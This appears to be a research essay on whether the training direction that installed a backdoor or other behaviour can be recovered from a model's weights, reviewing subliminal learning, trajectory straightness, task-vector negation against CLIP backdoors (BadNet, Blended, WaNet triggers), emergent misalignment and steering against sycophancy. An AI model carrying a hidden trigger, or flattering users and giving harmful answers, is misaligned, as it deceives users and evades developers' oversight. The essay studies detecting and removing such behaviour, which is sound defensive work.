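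s = η JᵀJΔ

and the inner product of this step with the teacher's displacement is

s · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative. It is zero only when the teacher's displacement makes no difference to the outputs on the chosen inputs.

This is probably the most encouraging result for the investigator, because further training gives a direction that provably doesn't oppose the weight change that installed the behaviour. But the student has to start at θ₀. The investigator's model already has the teacher's weights, so their outputs don't differ and the expected gradient is zero, as it was for replies the model wrote itself. If the student starts from a third set of weights, its outputs also differ from the teacher's for other reasons, and the inner product can have either sign. The theorem would mainly help someone who has the original model and can only send prompts to the trained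 one.

It also guarantees only the sign of the overlap, not its size. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) measured the size on a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match only the teacher's three spare outputs, on images of random noise. Although the student never trained on a digit, it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

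At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient the student was following with the gradient for recognising digits. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. For a network of about 270,000 weights, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.002. When they removed the component along the digit gradient from every step where the cosine was positive, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student learned to match the spare outputs as well as before. A component that makes up very little of the change in weights can therefore account for all of the behaviour.

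The theorem covers only one step, so this persistence over a few hundred steps is an empirical finding. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* notes that repeated steps keep working only while the Jacobian doesn't change much and the remaining difference in outputs still points towards the teacher.

Results for large language models are mixed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), full fine-tuning passed on no preference in any of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Plain gradient descent also passed on none, even when it reached a similarly low loss, but low-rank adapters trained with Adam passed preferences on reliably. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect is usually absent under full fine-tuning, but that adapters or explicit penalties on the change in weights can bring it out. However,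 *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer with neither low-rank adapters nor an adaptive optimiser, from a teacher steered directly rather than prompted.

None of this contradicts the theorem. In the standard experiment with language models, the teacher gets its love of cats from a prompt. No change in its weights produced that trait, so the student has no such change to follow. The experiments do show that a tendency in the gradient can be too weak to change behaviour, and that the optimiser and the adapter can affect whether it does.

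### How straight training paths are

If the weights move in a straight line during training, their total change gives the direction of every step. Researchers have measured straightness in several ways, and the resulting numbers aren't interchangeable.

In *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2024) saved a copy of an image classifier, ResNet50, after each of 90 epochs of training. They treated each copy's weights as an arrow from the origin, where every weight is zero, and averaged the cosine of the angle between arrows over all pairs of copies. This mean directional similarity was 0.764. Training without momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, or weight decay raised it to 0.979 but lowered accuracy from about 76% to 69%. They concluded that optimisation paths contain a lot of directional redundancy. Among the Pythia language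 models, the average rose with model size, from 0.650 to 0.815.

When cosines are measured from the origin, a high average may only mean that the weights didn't move far compared with their length. If a fine-tuned model's weights have length 100 and stay within a region of radius 1, every cosine is above 0.999, whatever route they took. Singh and colleagues explain the rise with size similarly, saying that in very wide networks, stable training keeps the weights pointing in almost the same direction as their initial values.

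They therefore also measured displacements from the starting weights. For ResNet50 trained with AdamW, the average cosine between pairs of displacements was between 0.81 and 0.90 in four runs, and 0.985 in a fifth with weight decay so strong that the network underfitted. These averages are higher than a random walk's, but a random walk with steps of equal length would already average 2/3, despite having no preferred direction. In millions of dimensions its steps are almost exactly perpendicular to one another, so the cosine between the displacements after s steps and after t steps (with s smaller) is √(s/t), which averages 2/3 over all pairs.

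Singh and colleagues also measured the angle between the weights' movement in one epoch and their movement in the next. In the original ResNet50 run, the angle soon exceeded 90 degrees, so each epoch partly undid the last, until a cut in the learning rate brought the angle back down. They attribute the large angles mainly to oscillation in the directions of highest curvature. The weights can therefore zigzag from epoch to epoch and still make steady progress overall.

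### Reinforcement learning and rank-one changes

Reinforcement learning on language models seems to give simpler changes. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on models trained for reasoning. The researchers took the change in each weight matrix after reinforcement learning and kept only its largest rank-one part, a single column multiplied by a single row. They rescaled this part to the length of the full change and added it to the original matrix. On average, the resulting models had 99% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. The researchers also reported that the rank-one part evolved almost linearly, with a linear fit explaining 91.4% of the variation on average (R² = 0.914). Supervised fine-tuning and distillation, in which a model trains on another model's outputs, showed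 neither property.

That R² measures how well the direction of the rank-one part fits the model's accuracy at each checkpoint, not whether the weights moved in a straight line. A direction with thousands of entries can closely fit a short list of accuracies even if the path bends. Their better evidence for a straight path is that they could predict later states from early ones with an average error below 5%. Rank one also describes the change in a matrix at one moment, so the column and row could both change direction during training while the rank stayed at one.

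*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a straight line to each weight over the course of training. Under reinforcement learning, more than 70% of weights had an R² above 0.7. Under supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, the values centred on about 0.4, which is no better than chance, since a straight line fitted to a one-dimensional random walk gives an R² of about 0.44 on average. The backdoor team used supervised fine-tuning, the less favourable case.

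They attribute the straightness to the noisy reward. A score for the final answer gives little information about individual tokens, so only patterns that recur across many successful replies remain after averaging. When they added noise to supervised training, its median R² rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.58. They also proved that, for the common algorithm GRPO, the gradient stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of the log-probability of successful replies. That average is computed at the original weights, so this theorem too describes the path in terms of a gradient at θ₀. The proof assumes that the network responds almost linearly to changes in its weights, and its error bound grows with distance from θ₀.

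### Why a random walk can look straight

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, warned against reading too much into low-dimensional pictures of training. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They proved that a long random walk in many dimensions also has most of its variation in the first few components, and found that two real training runs varied much like a random walk with drift.

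Their warning applies to a more recent result. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saved a checkpoint at each of 500 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. For each weight matrix, they found the single direction in weight space that best fits all the displacements from θ₀. The distance moved along that direction grew almost linearly, with R² above 0.98 for most matrices. They describe the path in the full weight space as curved.

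We can work out what the same analysis would give for a random walk with equal steps. The coefficient along the leading direction follows the first quarter of a sine wave, and a straight line fits that curve with an R² of 0.96. Their other measurements, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, are also close to the random-walk values:

| Quantity | Wei and colleagues | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| R² of a straight line fitted to the leading coefficient | above 0.98 for most matrices | 0.96 |
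| Leading direction's share of the variation in the top five | 81% (one matrix) | 84% |
| Cosine of the direction from the first 75 steps with the true displacement at step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| The same at step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Length of the displacement predicted for step 500, relative to the true one | 2.70 | 2.47 |

Most of the movement in weight space could therefore be noise, but a random walk wouldn't improve a model's mathematics, so the part that matters for behaviour can't be noise. The simplest reading is that there is a small, steady drift inside a large random movement. Results from Wei and colleagues fit this. They used the first 75 steps to predict the weights at step 500. The predicted model solved 71.6% of problems on the MATH test and the trained model solved 71.5%, although their displacements from θ₀ were about 70 degrees apart.

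Individual weights in Wang and colleagues' runs seem to follow straighter paths than this. That may just be because their runs were longer, since drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random movement grows only with the square root of that number.

A line that fits the past well may still predict the future badly. In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) fitted straight lines to the rank-one parts of the change at the first ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. Across four models, the predictions were poor for more than half of the updates, and for some the R² was below −0.5, which is worse than predicting the average every time. A line fitted to the first part of a random walk also fits that part well and then misses what follows.

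### A path that turns

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with a rank-one adapter and reported that the adapter's direction rotated abruptly while the model was learning to be misaligned.

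Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how to measure the rotation. Treat the adapter's single column (or its single row) as a vector v, take it at steps t − 5, t and t + 5, and compute

cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t)

Both differences start from the present vector. On a straight path they point in opposite directions, which gives −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1.

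Noise can produce the same cosine as a turn. If training pauses and the vector only jitters, the two differences are nearly perpendicular and the cosine rises to about 0. Rao and colleagues therefore left out steps where the vector had barely moved. When they trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, they saw a spike at about step 200 of the first round. Two later rounds, one on safe advice and one on risky advice, showed a series of peaks and troughs instead. They found no correlation between the spike and the share of misaligned answers, although the answers they cite came from runs with larger, rank-32 adapters. The rotation may be real in Turner and colleagues' runs, but it doesn't seem to be a dependable sign that a model is becoming misaligned.

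The displacement between the start and end of a path doesn't show any turns in between. Suppose an adapter's vector moves 1 unit in one direction and then 3 units at a right angle to it. The displacement is (1, 3), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the second leg and 0.32 with the first. Further training in the direction of the second leg would closely match the displacement that installed the behaviour, and the investigator could easily miss the first leg, which may have started the behaviour. The straight line between the two ends would also pass through weights that the model never had.

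### Straight paths and recoverable paths

Even if the weights moved in a straight line, it may be impossible to recover their path from its end. An investigator who knew the line's direction would still need to know how far back to go, because any earlier point on the line could be the start. Wei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues predicted forwards, from a known start, several early checkpoints and the number of steps. Even with that information, Wei and colleagues' predictions failed when extended too far. When they fitted the first 50 steps of Qwen3-8B's training, the model predicted for step 500 scored 84.7% on MATH, but the one for step 1,000 scored 22.7%, below the 73.9% the model had before any reinforcement learning.

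The present gradient may not even give the direction of the original change in weights. GRPO scores each reply relative to the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. Once a behaviour is saturated, every reply in most groups gets the same score, so the part of the gradient that comes from score differences within those groups is zero, however straight the path was. The same happens with the simple loss L = ½a². Models that start at a = 1 and a = −5 both move in a straight line to a = 0, where the gradient is zero and nothing shows which side either model came from.

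But a curved path can be recoverable in principle. In the two-weight example, the path bends sharply, yet an investigator who knew the loss function and the training time could run the equations backwards from the final weights to the exact starting point. In practice, running them backwards for 10 units of time multiplies any error in the fast weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If rounding changes the final value of that weight by 0.0001, the reconstructed starting value is off by 2.2, more than twice the distance the weight travelled during training.

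## Subtracting a direction obtained by training further

A developer can remove a reply by training the model further on it, measuring the re-training displacement r, and moving the weights the opposite way, to θ₂ − αr, where α sets the size of the step. Researchers call this negation. Several teams have tried it on behaviours their models already had, and it often works. These results support the fourth premise, but they would support the second only if a direction that removes a behaviour had to resemble the one that installed it.

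### Toxic text from GPT-2

GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, sometimes writes toxic text because of its pre-training data. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on online comments with very high toxicity scores and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Each version of the model generated 1,000 passages from the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial", and a classifier counted the toxic ones. The researchers also measured each version's perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

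| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus that change | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Original plus a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

The random vector had no effect, so the effect of negation depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the weights. Gradient ascent, which updates the weights to raise the loss on the toxic comments, produced no toxic passages, but only because it destroyed the model. The effect of negation grew with model size. In GPT-2 Small, the share of toxic passages fell from 3.7% to 2.5%, a difference of 12 passages that could easily be chance.

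Toxicity was far from saturated here. Even after a provocative opening, fewer than one passage in twenty was toxic, so the model could still learn a lot from the comments. Ilharco and colleagues warn that subtraction is harder when a model already strongly shows the behaviour. Across their image-recognition tasks, subtraction tended to lower accuracy most where fine-tuning had raised it most. They suspect that a small gain from fine-tuning gives a less clear direction, much as one would expect from the weak gradients of saturated behaviours.

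One exception to this pattern was a large version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies an image by matching it to text descriptions. It began with 76.4% accuracy on handwritten digits, and fine-tuning could add only 23 points, but subtracting the direction reduced its accuracy to 2.7%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the edited model was avoiding the right answers, which it could hardly do without some remaining ability to recognise digits.

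Later work on language models has been less encouraging. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), subtracting an ordinary toxicity vector from Llama-2-7B didn't reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The fix was to compare the vector with those from seven unrelated fine-tuned models, some trained on physics books or novels, and subtract only the part it didn't share with them. Apparently, some of the changes caused by training on toxic text would also result from training on any other text.

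The recipe has nevertheless become a baseline for unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen data. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes training on the data until the model overfits and then subtracting the change, and explains that this moves the weights away from the trajectory the data induced. But this measures only the trajectory of the second round of training, and the explanation assumes that the first round followed the same one.

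### Removing backdoors from CLIP

The closest test of negation on a saturated behaviour comes from Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*. They fine-tuned the image encoder of a public CLIP model on one of three datasets: CIFAR100 (small photographs in 100 classes), SUN397 (scenes) or a subset of ImageNet (general photographs). In 3% of the training images, they inserted a trigger and changed the label to a target such as "orange". The triggers included a small patch of random noise (BadNet), faint noise over the whole image (Blended) and a slight warping of the image (WaNet). The fine-tuned models gave the target label for 91% to almost 100% of test images with the trigger.

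They then trained each model further on 2,000 new examples, all with the trigger and the target label. They subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get r, and set the weights to θ₂ − αr. To choose α, they tried a range of values on separate validation images.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success before and after | Accuracy of public CLIP | Accuracy of backdoored model | Accuracy after subtraction |
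|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, BadNet | 99.96% → 0.02% | 62.46% | 88.77% | 85.61% |
| CIFAR100, WaNet | 99.72% → 0.04% | 62.46% | 88.66% | 87.61% |
| SUN397, BadNet | 91.40% → 1.25% | 61.46% | 74.43% | 70.68% |
| ImageNet, BadNet | 93.56% → 1.96% | 59.58% | 67.23% | 63.85% |

Abdelraheem and colleagues report that the edited models keep, on average, about 96% of their accuracy on clean images, those without a trigger. The public CLIP model is a stricter comparison, because anyone could remove the backdoor by going back to it. On CIFAR100 with the BadNet trigger, subtraction removed 3.2 of the 26.3 points of clean accuracy that fine-tuning had added, or 12%. On ImageNet it removed 44% of the gain. Subtraction is clearly better than going back to the public model, but it loses more of the benefit of fine-tuning than the 96% figure suggests.

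Subtracting the direction worked well even on behaviours with little loss left because the team trained with AdamW, which largely makes up for small gradients, and because every example had the real trigger, so most of the remaining loss probably concerned the backdoor. The choice of examples mattered, not the amount of training. Mixing clean images into the 2,000 examples made the results worse, while adding more triggered examples brought no clear improvement. On CIFAR100, the further training took fewer than 100 steps, compared with about 2,000 for the original fine-tuning.

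A larger test used CLIP's image and text encoders together. The team fine-tuned the model on 500,000 image–caption pairs, 1,500 of which had a trigger and a caption mentioning a banana. Training it further on 1,500 triggered pairs and subtracting the resulting direction cut the BadNet attack's success rate from 84.48% to 0.38%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.69% to 59.28%. CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes on 100,000 clean pairs, reduced the success rate to 4.11% and clean accuracy to 51.41%.

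Subtraction can also work when the defender has to guess the trigger. An existing tool, DECREE, searches for a small pattern that makes the encoder represent all images similarly. The team trained the backdoored model on images with this pattern, labelled with whatever class the pattern produced, and subtracted the resulting change. The success rate of the real BadNet attack fell to 0.33%, and those of the Blended and WaNet attacks fell below 1%. On a larger CLIP model, 15.28% of BadNet attacks still succeeded. The approach can't be used against BadCLIP, a trigger optimised for CLIP models, because DECREE doesn't detect it.

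This is much easier with the original model at hand, as a backdoor triggered by a pattern of faint waves shows. The team's guess at the pattern made the backdoored model answer "television", but the public CLIP model gave the same answer, so it came from an old bias and not the backdoor. The team then compared the two models' logits and found that the real target was "banana", the answer towards which they had shifted most.

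Removing other saturated behaviours has done more harm to models' remaining abilities. In *Unmerge*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) used negation as a baseline for making image classifiers forget groups of classes that they had learned almost perfectly. When the classifiers had started from pre-trained weights, accuracy on the forgotten classes of CIFAR100 fell to 2.3% on average. Test accuracy was 72.8%, against 80.5% for models retrained without those classes. Tang and colleagues attribute the lower test accuracy to overlap between the subtracted vector and directions needed for the other classes.

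### Removal without a measured match

Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that a backdoored model's weights separate into a clean component and a triggered one. In their experiment nothing happened between learning the backdoor and the investigation, so θ₁ = θ₂ and the whole change from fine-tuning is u = θ₂ − θ₀. They define the clean component as the remainder after subtraction:

c = u − αr

It follows that u = c + αr, but this holds by definition for any vector r, even a random one. It therefore can't show that the original training moved the weights along r.

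Their further check is somewhat informative. They measured how often a model's predictions change when both components are present instead of only the relevant one, over a range of coefficients. When both components have their full size, the comparison on clean images is between the edited model, θ₀ + c, and the backdoored model, θ₀ + c + αr. Agreement means that subtraction left ordinary predictions unchanged, which the accuracy scores already suggested. On triggered images, the comparison is between θ₀ + αr and the backdoored model. Agreement would mean that adding αr to the public CLIP model is enough to install the backdoor.

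They report large regions of low error around the centre of their plots. Error is bound to be low near zero coefficients, because neither component has much effect there. Even if αr does install the backdoor by itself, the original training could have installed it through a different change. The cosine between r and u would measure how closely the two directions match, but the study doesn't report it, although the team had all the weights needed to compute it. The text and tables also don't list the chosen values of α, which would show how far back the weights had to go relative to the short further training. The study does report that changing α by 10% either way makes little difference for the WaNet trigger.

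Even cos(u, r) would be an imprecise test, because u includes everything the model learned about clean images. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) obtains a better target by fine-tuning one model with the backdoor and another without it on the same task, then subtracting the second from the first. Comparing this backdoor vector with r would test the second premise quite directly.

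Such comparisons need a careful baseline, though, because two backdoor vectors can have a high cosine just from sharing a model. For example, two vectors might use the same backdoored model and different clean ones, as in Pawlak and colleagues' procedure for merging them. If the three models' individual deviations are equally long and perpendicular, the shared model alone gives a cosine of 0.5, which is within the range of 0.39 to 0.72 that Pawlak and colleagues report for pairs of backdoor vectors.

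Tang and colleagues did measure the match in weight space. Their method uses the network's internal activations to estimate the component to subtract, without further training. They applied it to a classifier that had learned 100 classes and made it forget five kinds of tree. They then retrained from the same pre-trained weights without the trees, which gives the model that ideal forgetting should produce. For each model, they computed the displacement from the pre-trained weights and its cosine with the retrained model's displacement.

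| Model compared with the retrained one | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Original, which still recognises trees | 0.691 |
| Three versions edited to forget trees | 0.683 to 0.688 |
| Other models retrained without trees | 0.684 to 0.688 |

Removing what a model had learned about the trees clearly changed its answers but did not bring it closer to the ideal, as measured by cosine similarity, because the resulting change was small compared with the ordinary variation between training runs.

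The models in the last row started from the same weights and trained on the same data in a different order, yet their displacements had a cosine of only about 0.69. An investigator who trains further from θ₂, on new examples and without the rest of the original data, can hardly expect a closer match. When Tang and colleagues trained from random weights instead, the cosine was about 0.005 for every comparison, including the one between two models retrained on identical data. With a cosine that low, even repeating the original training with only the order of the data changed would fail as a test of direction.

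### How different directions can remove one behaviour

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and gives a certain reply whenever a + b is above 0.5. Both weights start at zero, and the original training raises a to 1, so the installing displacement is (1, 0). The reply depends equally on both weights, so further training raises them equally and r points along (1, 1). Subtracting (0.5, 0.5) leaves the weights at (0.5, −0.5). Their sum is now zero, so the model no longer gives the reply, even though r has a cosine of only 0.71 with the installing displacement and the weights haven't returned to their starting point.

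A developer could also remove the reply by lowering b by 1 and leaving a unchanged, which would make the weights (1, −1). This edit is perpendicular to the displacement that installed the reply, and it keeps all of the change that the original training made to a. A later change that raised b would bring the reply back.

A large network has far more such alternatives. For small steps, the change in a reply's log-odds is approximately the inner product of the step with their gradient, so any small step with a negative inner product makes the reply less likely. Requiring that 1,000 other outputs stay the same removes at most 1,000 dimensions out of billions. Some of the remaining directions need much longer steps than others to have the same effect, and long steps do damage that this approximation leaves out. But the geometry doesn't show which direction the original training took.

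In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2024) fine-tuned CLIP up to 30 times on the same data, varying settings such as the learning rate and how they altered the images, and compared the signs of the resulting weight changes. Only 7% to 10% of the weights moved in the same direction in all 30 runs, though that count treats weights frozen during training as disagreeing. Practically no weights would agree across 30 runs by chance, so the runs did share some changes. The rest of the changes in each run depended at least partly on the settings. When the changes were subtracted to remove what the model had learned, accuracy on the data to be forgotten varied by up to 15 percentage points with the settings.

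They then subtracted the two parts of the average change separately. CLIP began with 59.6% accuracy on a dataset of car models. Subtracting only the weights with consistent signs lowered this to 27.4%, and subtracting only the others lowered it to 40.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the measure of damage, was about 60% in both cases. The two vectors have no nonzero entries in common, so they are exactly perpendicular, yet each weakened the same ability. In a similar test by Ilharco and colleagues, a random vector lowered accuracy on cars only to 54.1%, so the drop to 40.2% probably isn't just damage.

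In the CLIP backdoor study, Abdelraheem and colleagues similarly took trigger vectors from a backdoored ImageNet model and subtracted them from models trained separately on other datasets. Neither of the models described here had its own weights used to produce the vectors. On a CIFAR100 model with the same BadNet trigger and target label, attack success fell from 99.93% to 0.02%. On a SUN397 model with the same trigger but a different target, it fell from 91.20% to 0.99%. In one case, with the Blended trigger, the subtraction also lowered the SUN397 model's clean accuracy from 74.81% to 62.91%, close to the public model's 61.46%.

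They suggest that the vector captures a general link from a trigger to misclassification. All the models started from the same CLIP weights, which may be why the link is in a similar place in each. Pawlak and colleagues propose subtracting a vector obtained from a simple white-square trigger to weaken backdoors unknown to the defender. They report that this works against triggers optimised to exploit weaknesses in the pre-trained model. If a vector from one model can disable a backdoor in another, successful removal is poor evidence of how either model learned it.

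### Negation and gradient ascent

For one small step of plain gradient descent, negation and gradient ascent are the same edit. Since r = −ηg for such a step, subtracting r moves the weights by +ηg. The two methods come apart over many steps because they follow gradients at different places. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ in some direction, and with g now standing for the starting gradient in that direction, k steps give these total movements:

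- negation (with α = 1): g · [1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ] / λ
- gradient ascent: g · [(1 + ηλ)ᵏ − 1] / λ

Suppose the learning rate is small and the steps add up to kη = 1. In a fairly flat direction with λ = 0.1, negation and ascent move the weights by similar amounts, 0.95g and 1.05g. In a steep direction with λ = 10, negation moves them by 0.1g and ascent by about 2,200g. Training downhill settles in steep directions and stops, so negation has only a small displacement to reverse, while training uphill moves faster the further it goes.

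Saturation also makes plain gradient ascent hard to time. If a single token has probability 0.999 and ascent acts directly on its log-odds, the factor 1 − p makes the start very slow. The probability takes about 1,000 units of time to fall to 0.5, then only another 8 to fall to 0.001. Stopping slightly early leaves the behaviour almost unchanged, and the loss has no maximum to stop the process later. Adam's rescaling makes the speed more even but doesn't provide a stopping point.

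Gradient ascent went much too far in the GPT-2 experiment, but not far enough in a comparison that Kim and colleagues report. In that comparison, a small image classifier was supposed to forget a random tenth of its training images. After gradient ascent, it still got 99.3% of those images right, while a model retrained without them got 94.8%. Negation brought accuracy on those images to 94.9%, almost exactly the right level, but lowered accuracy on new images to 91.5%, compared with 94.3% for the retrained model.

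Abdelraheem and colleagues compared gradient ascent with negation epoch by epoch on their backdoored CLIP models. One or two epochs of ascent could match negation, but further epochs often caused sharp drops in clean accuracy, while negation stayed steady. Ascent was even less reliable with guessed triggers, leaving 76.40% of Blended attacks working on the smaller CLIP model, compared with 0.90% for negation. They attribute negation's stability to moving only along a fixed direction.

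Some of the difference comes from how researchers run the comparison. They tune negation's coefficient on validation data, but often judge gradient ascent only by its final weights. Ilharco and colleagues gave ascent the same advantage on image tasks by moving only part of the way from the original weights to the ascended ones. This produced a better trade-off between forgetting and damage than negation did, and they recommend it for behaviours that a model already shows strongly. Ascent can evidently find a good direction, and its main fault is going too far along it.

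### Contrasting two opposite fine-tunes

A re-training displacement also reflects the style and length of the examples. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger cancel much of this by fine-tuning the same model twice. They first have a model answer simple questions under an instruction to show some trait, and then under an instruction to show its opposite. They remove the instructions, fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, and subtract:

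w = θ₊ − θ₋

They call moving a model's weights along w, in either direction, contrastive weight steering.

We can see why this helps by splitting each change into parts. Let b be the part due to the trait, s the part due to shared features of the two datasets, and n₊ and n₋ the noise in the two runs. If the opposite trait produces the opposite change, then

θ₊ = θ₀ + s + b + n₊

θ₋ = θ₀ + s − b + n₋

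w = 2b + n₊ − n₋

Subtraction cancels the shared part, s. Suppose b has length 1, s has length 3, each noise vector has length 1, and all of them are perpendicular. A single fine-tune then has a cosine of 0.30 with b, and the contrast has a cosine of 0.82. The remaining error comes from the noise, which subtraction doesn't cancel.

That noise could be considerable even when the data don't change. In an informal experiment on a small Qwen 2.5 model, a researcher trained low-rank adapters for several steps on the same batch and compared the resulting weights. The cosine similarities were high for matrices with 6,144 or 24,576 entries, where chance would give about 0.01, but lower than the researcher had expected. Averaging several runs would reduce the noise but require more training.

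Fierro and Roger tested weight steering on sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They compared it with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. On questions unlike the training examples, weight steering usually controlled sycophancy better before damaging the model's general abilities. It was particularly good at changing the content of answers, where activation steering often changed only the tone.

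In one experiment, the researchers knew exactly where the sycophancy came from. They fine-tuned a model on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed an answer that was always right, then tested it on problems where the user was always wrong. Subtracting the sycophancy direction made the model less likely to accept wrong answers and kept most of what it had learned about the task. This worked even though the direction came from answers to unrelated questions, written under an instruction to be sycophantic, which did not resemble the arithmetic data that had caused the sycophancy.

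Contrasting two opposite training runs doesn't solve the problem of saturation. If a model already flatters users almost every time, the trait part of θ₊ is close to zero, and nearly all of the trait part of w comes from the run on the opposite behaviour. Subtracting w therefore mostly moves the model towards θ₋, the copy trained to be frank. This may be a good way to make a model less sycophantic, but the useful information comes from training against the behaviour rather than from further training on it.

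Fierro and Roger also used cosines to recognise what a fine-tuning run had done to a model. They built an "evil" direction from contrasting answers to personality questions, and other directions from datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then computed the cosine between each direction and the change in a model's weights over a new fine-tuning run. With a few odd exceptions, the cosines were higher for runs on data that causes emergent misalignment, so they could identify these runs without finding a prompt on which the model misbehaved. They call the evidence preliminary and doubt that a developer could decide what to do from a single, possibly unreliable number.

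This is the best sign so far that a direction from one round of training can match a displacement from another. The comparison requires the weights from before the run, which the investigator may not have. The cosine is useful as an alarm because different harmful datasets push the weights in similar directions. The more similar those directions are, the less a high cosine helps identify which dataset a model was trained on.

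## Same behaviour, different training histories

If different training runs result in nearly the same model, the finished model contains little evidence of which run produced it. How much evidence remains depends on path dependence, the degree to which the order and details of training, and not only the data and objective, affect the final model.

### Where path dependence comes from

Suppose a model takes one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B. By the time it computes B's gradient, A has already moved the weights. If g_A, g_B, H_A and H_B are the gradients and Hessians at the starting weights, the total movement is about

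−η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

In the opposite order, the last term is η² H_A g_B, so the two orders lead to slightly different weights. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) explains that the order doesn't affect the final solution when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but can decide which solution training approaches when the loss isn't convex, as in neural networks.

*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists two further ways that earlier training affects later training: the running averages in optimisers such as Adam, and data samplers that more often choose examples that had a high loss. Researchers have no agreed test for separating these effects from that of the path through weight space.

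Path dependence can be low in one respect and high in another. Two runs might reach the same loss but give different answers to inputs unlike their training data. They might also give the same answers to those inputs but compute them by different mechanisms. A developer who repeats a run and gets the same benchmark score learns something about the loss and perhaps about behaviour, but very little about mechanism. The investigator already knows what the model does, so inferring its history depends on whether a different history would have produced different weights or a different mechanism.

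Repeating a run with many random seeds can also miss path dependence. Suppose only one in 10¹⁵ random starting points leads to a different end state. Nobody would find that end state by trying seeds, but a small deliberate change to training might reach it easily. In an informal demonstration, a researcher trained a two-layer network on toy data with a penalty on the size of its weights, then removed the penalty after about 100 steps. For at least 5,000 more steps, the network kept a different decision boundary from the one it learned when trained without the penalty.

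For a behaviour that arose by accident, it seems fair to object that this isn't path dependence in a useful sense, because the path hardly matters among the runs that people ordinarily do. But a backdoor is a deliberate intervention, so an investigator who suspects one can't assume that the model's history was ordinary.

### Same weights, or only the same behaviour

If two training histories end at exactly the same weights, every gradient, re-training run and test of behaviour gives the same result for both, apart from random variation, so no measurement of the model can provide evidence for one history over the other. A measurement might distinguish the histories if they end at different weights that produce the same behaviour.

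A classifier might have two weights, a for an animal's shape and b for the background. In a picture of a cow on grass, both cues count towards "cow", so the score is a + b. In a picture of a cow on a beach, the background counts against it, so the score is a − b. A logistic function turns the score into the probability of "cow".

| Weights (a, b) | Cow on grass: probability | Cow on grass: descent direction | Cow on beach: probability | Cow on beach: descent direction |
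|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0.9975 | (0.0025, 0.0025) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (6, 0) | 0.9975 | (0.0025, 0.0025) | 0.9975 | (0.0025, −0.0025) |
| (0, 6) | 0.9975 | (0.0025, 0.0025) | 0.0025 | (0.9975, −0.9975) |

A model could reach (3, 3) by learning about shape first and background second, or in the reverse order, and no picture would reveal which order it followed. The models at (6, 0) and (0, 6) must have learned different things, but on ordinary pictures even their gradients are identical. On the beach picture their gradients differ, but only in size. Adam's rescaling would largely hide that difference, and the investigator could learn as much by reading the model's answer.

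Gradients can sometimes reveal differences between models that behave identically. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, in successive layers, and its score is the input multiplied by both. Models with (a, b) = (3, 1) and (1, 3) give the same score to every input. But for a positive input, the directions that raise their scores fastest are (1, 3) and (3, 1), which have a cosine similarity of only 0.6.

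These directions also contain information about the past. Under gradient flow, a changes at a rate proportional to b, and b changes at a rate proportional to a, with the same constant, so a² − b² never changes. If the model at (3, 1) started with a score of zero, it must have started at about (2.83, 0). It has therefore moved by about (0.17, 1), and the cosine between this displacement and its present direction is 0.99. Under the same assumption, the model at (1, 3) must have started at about (0, 2.83).

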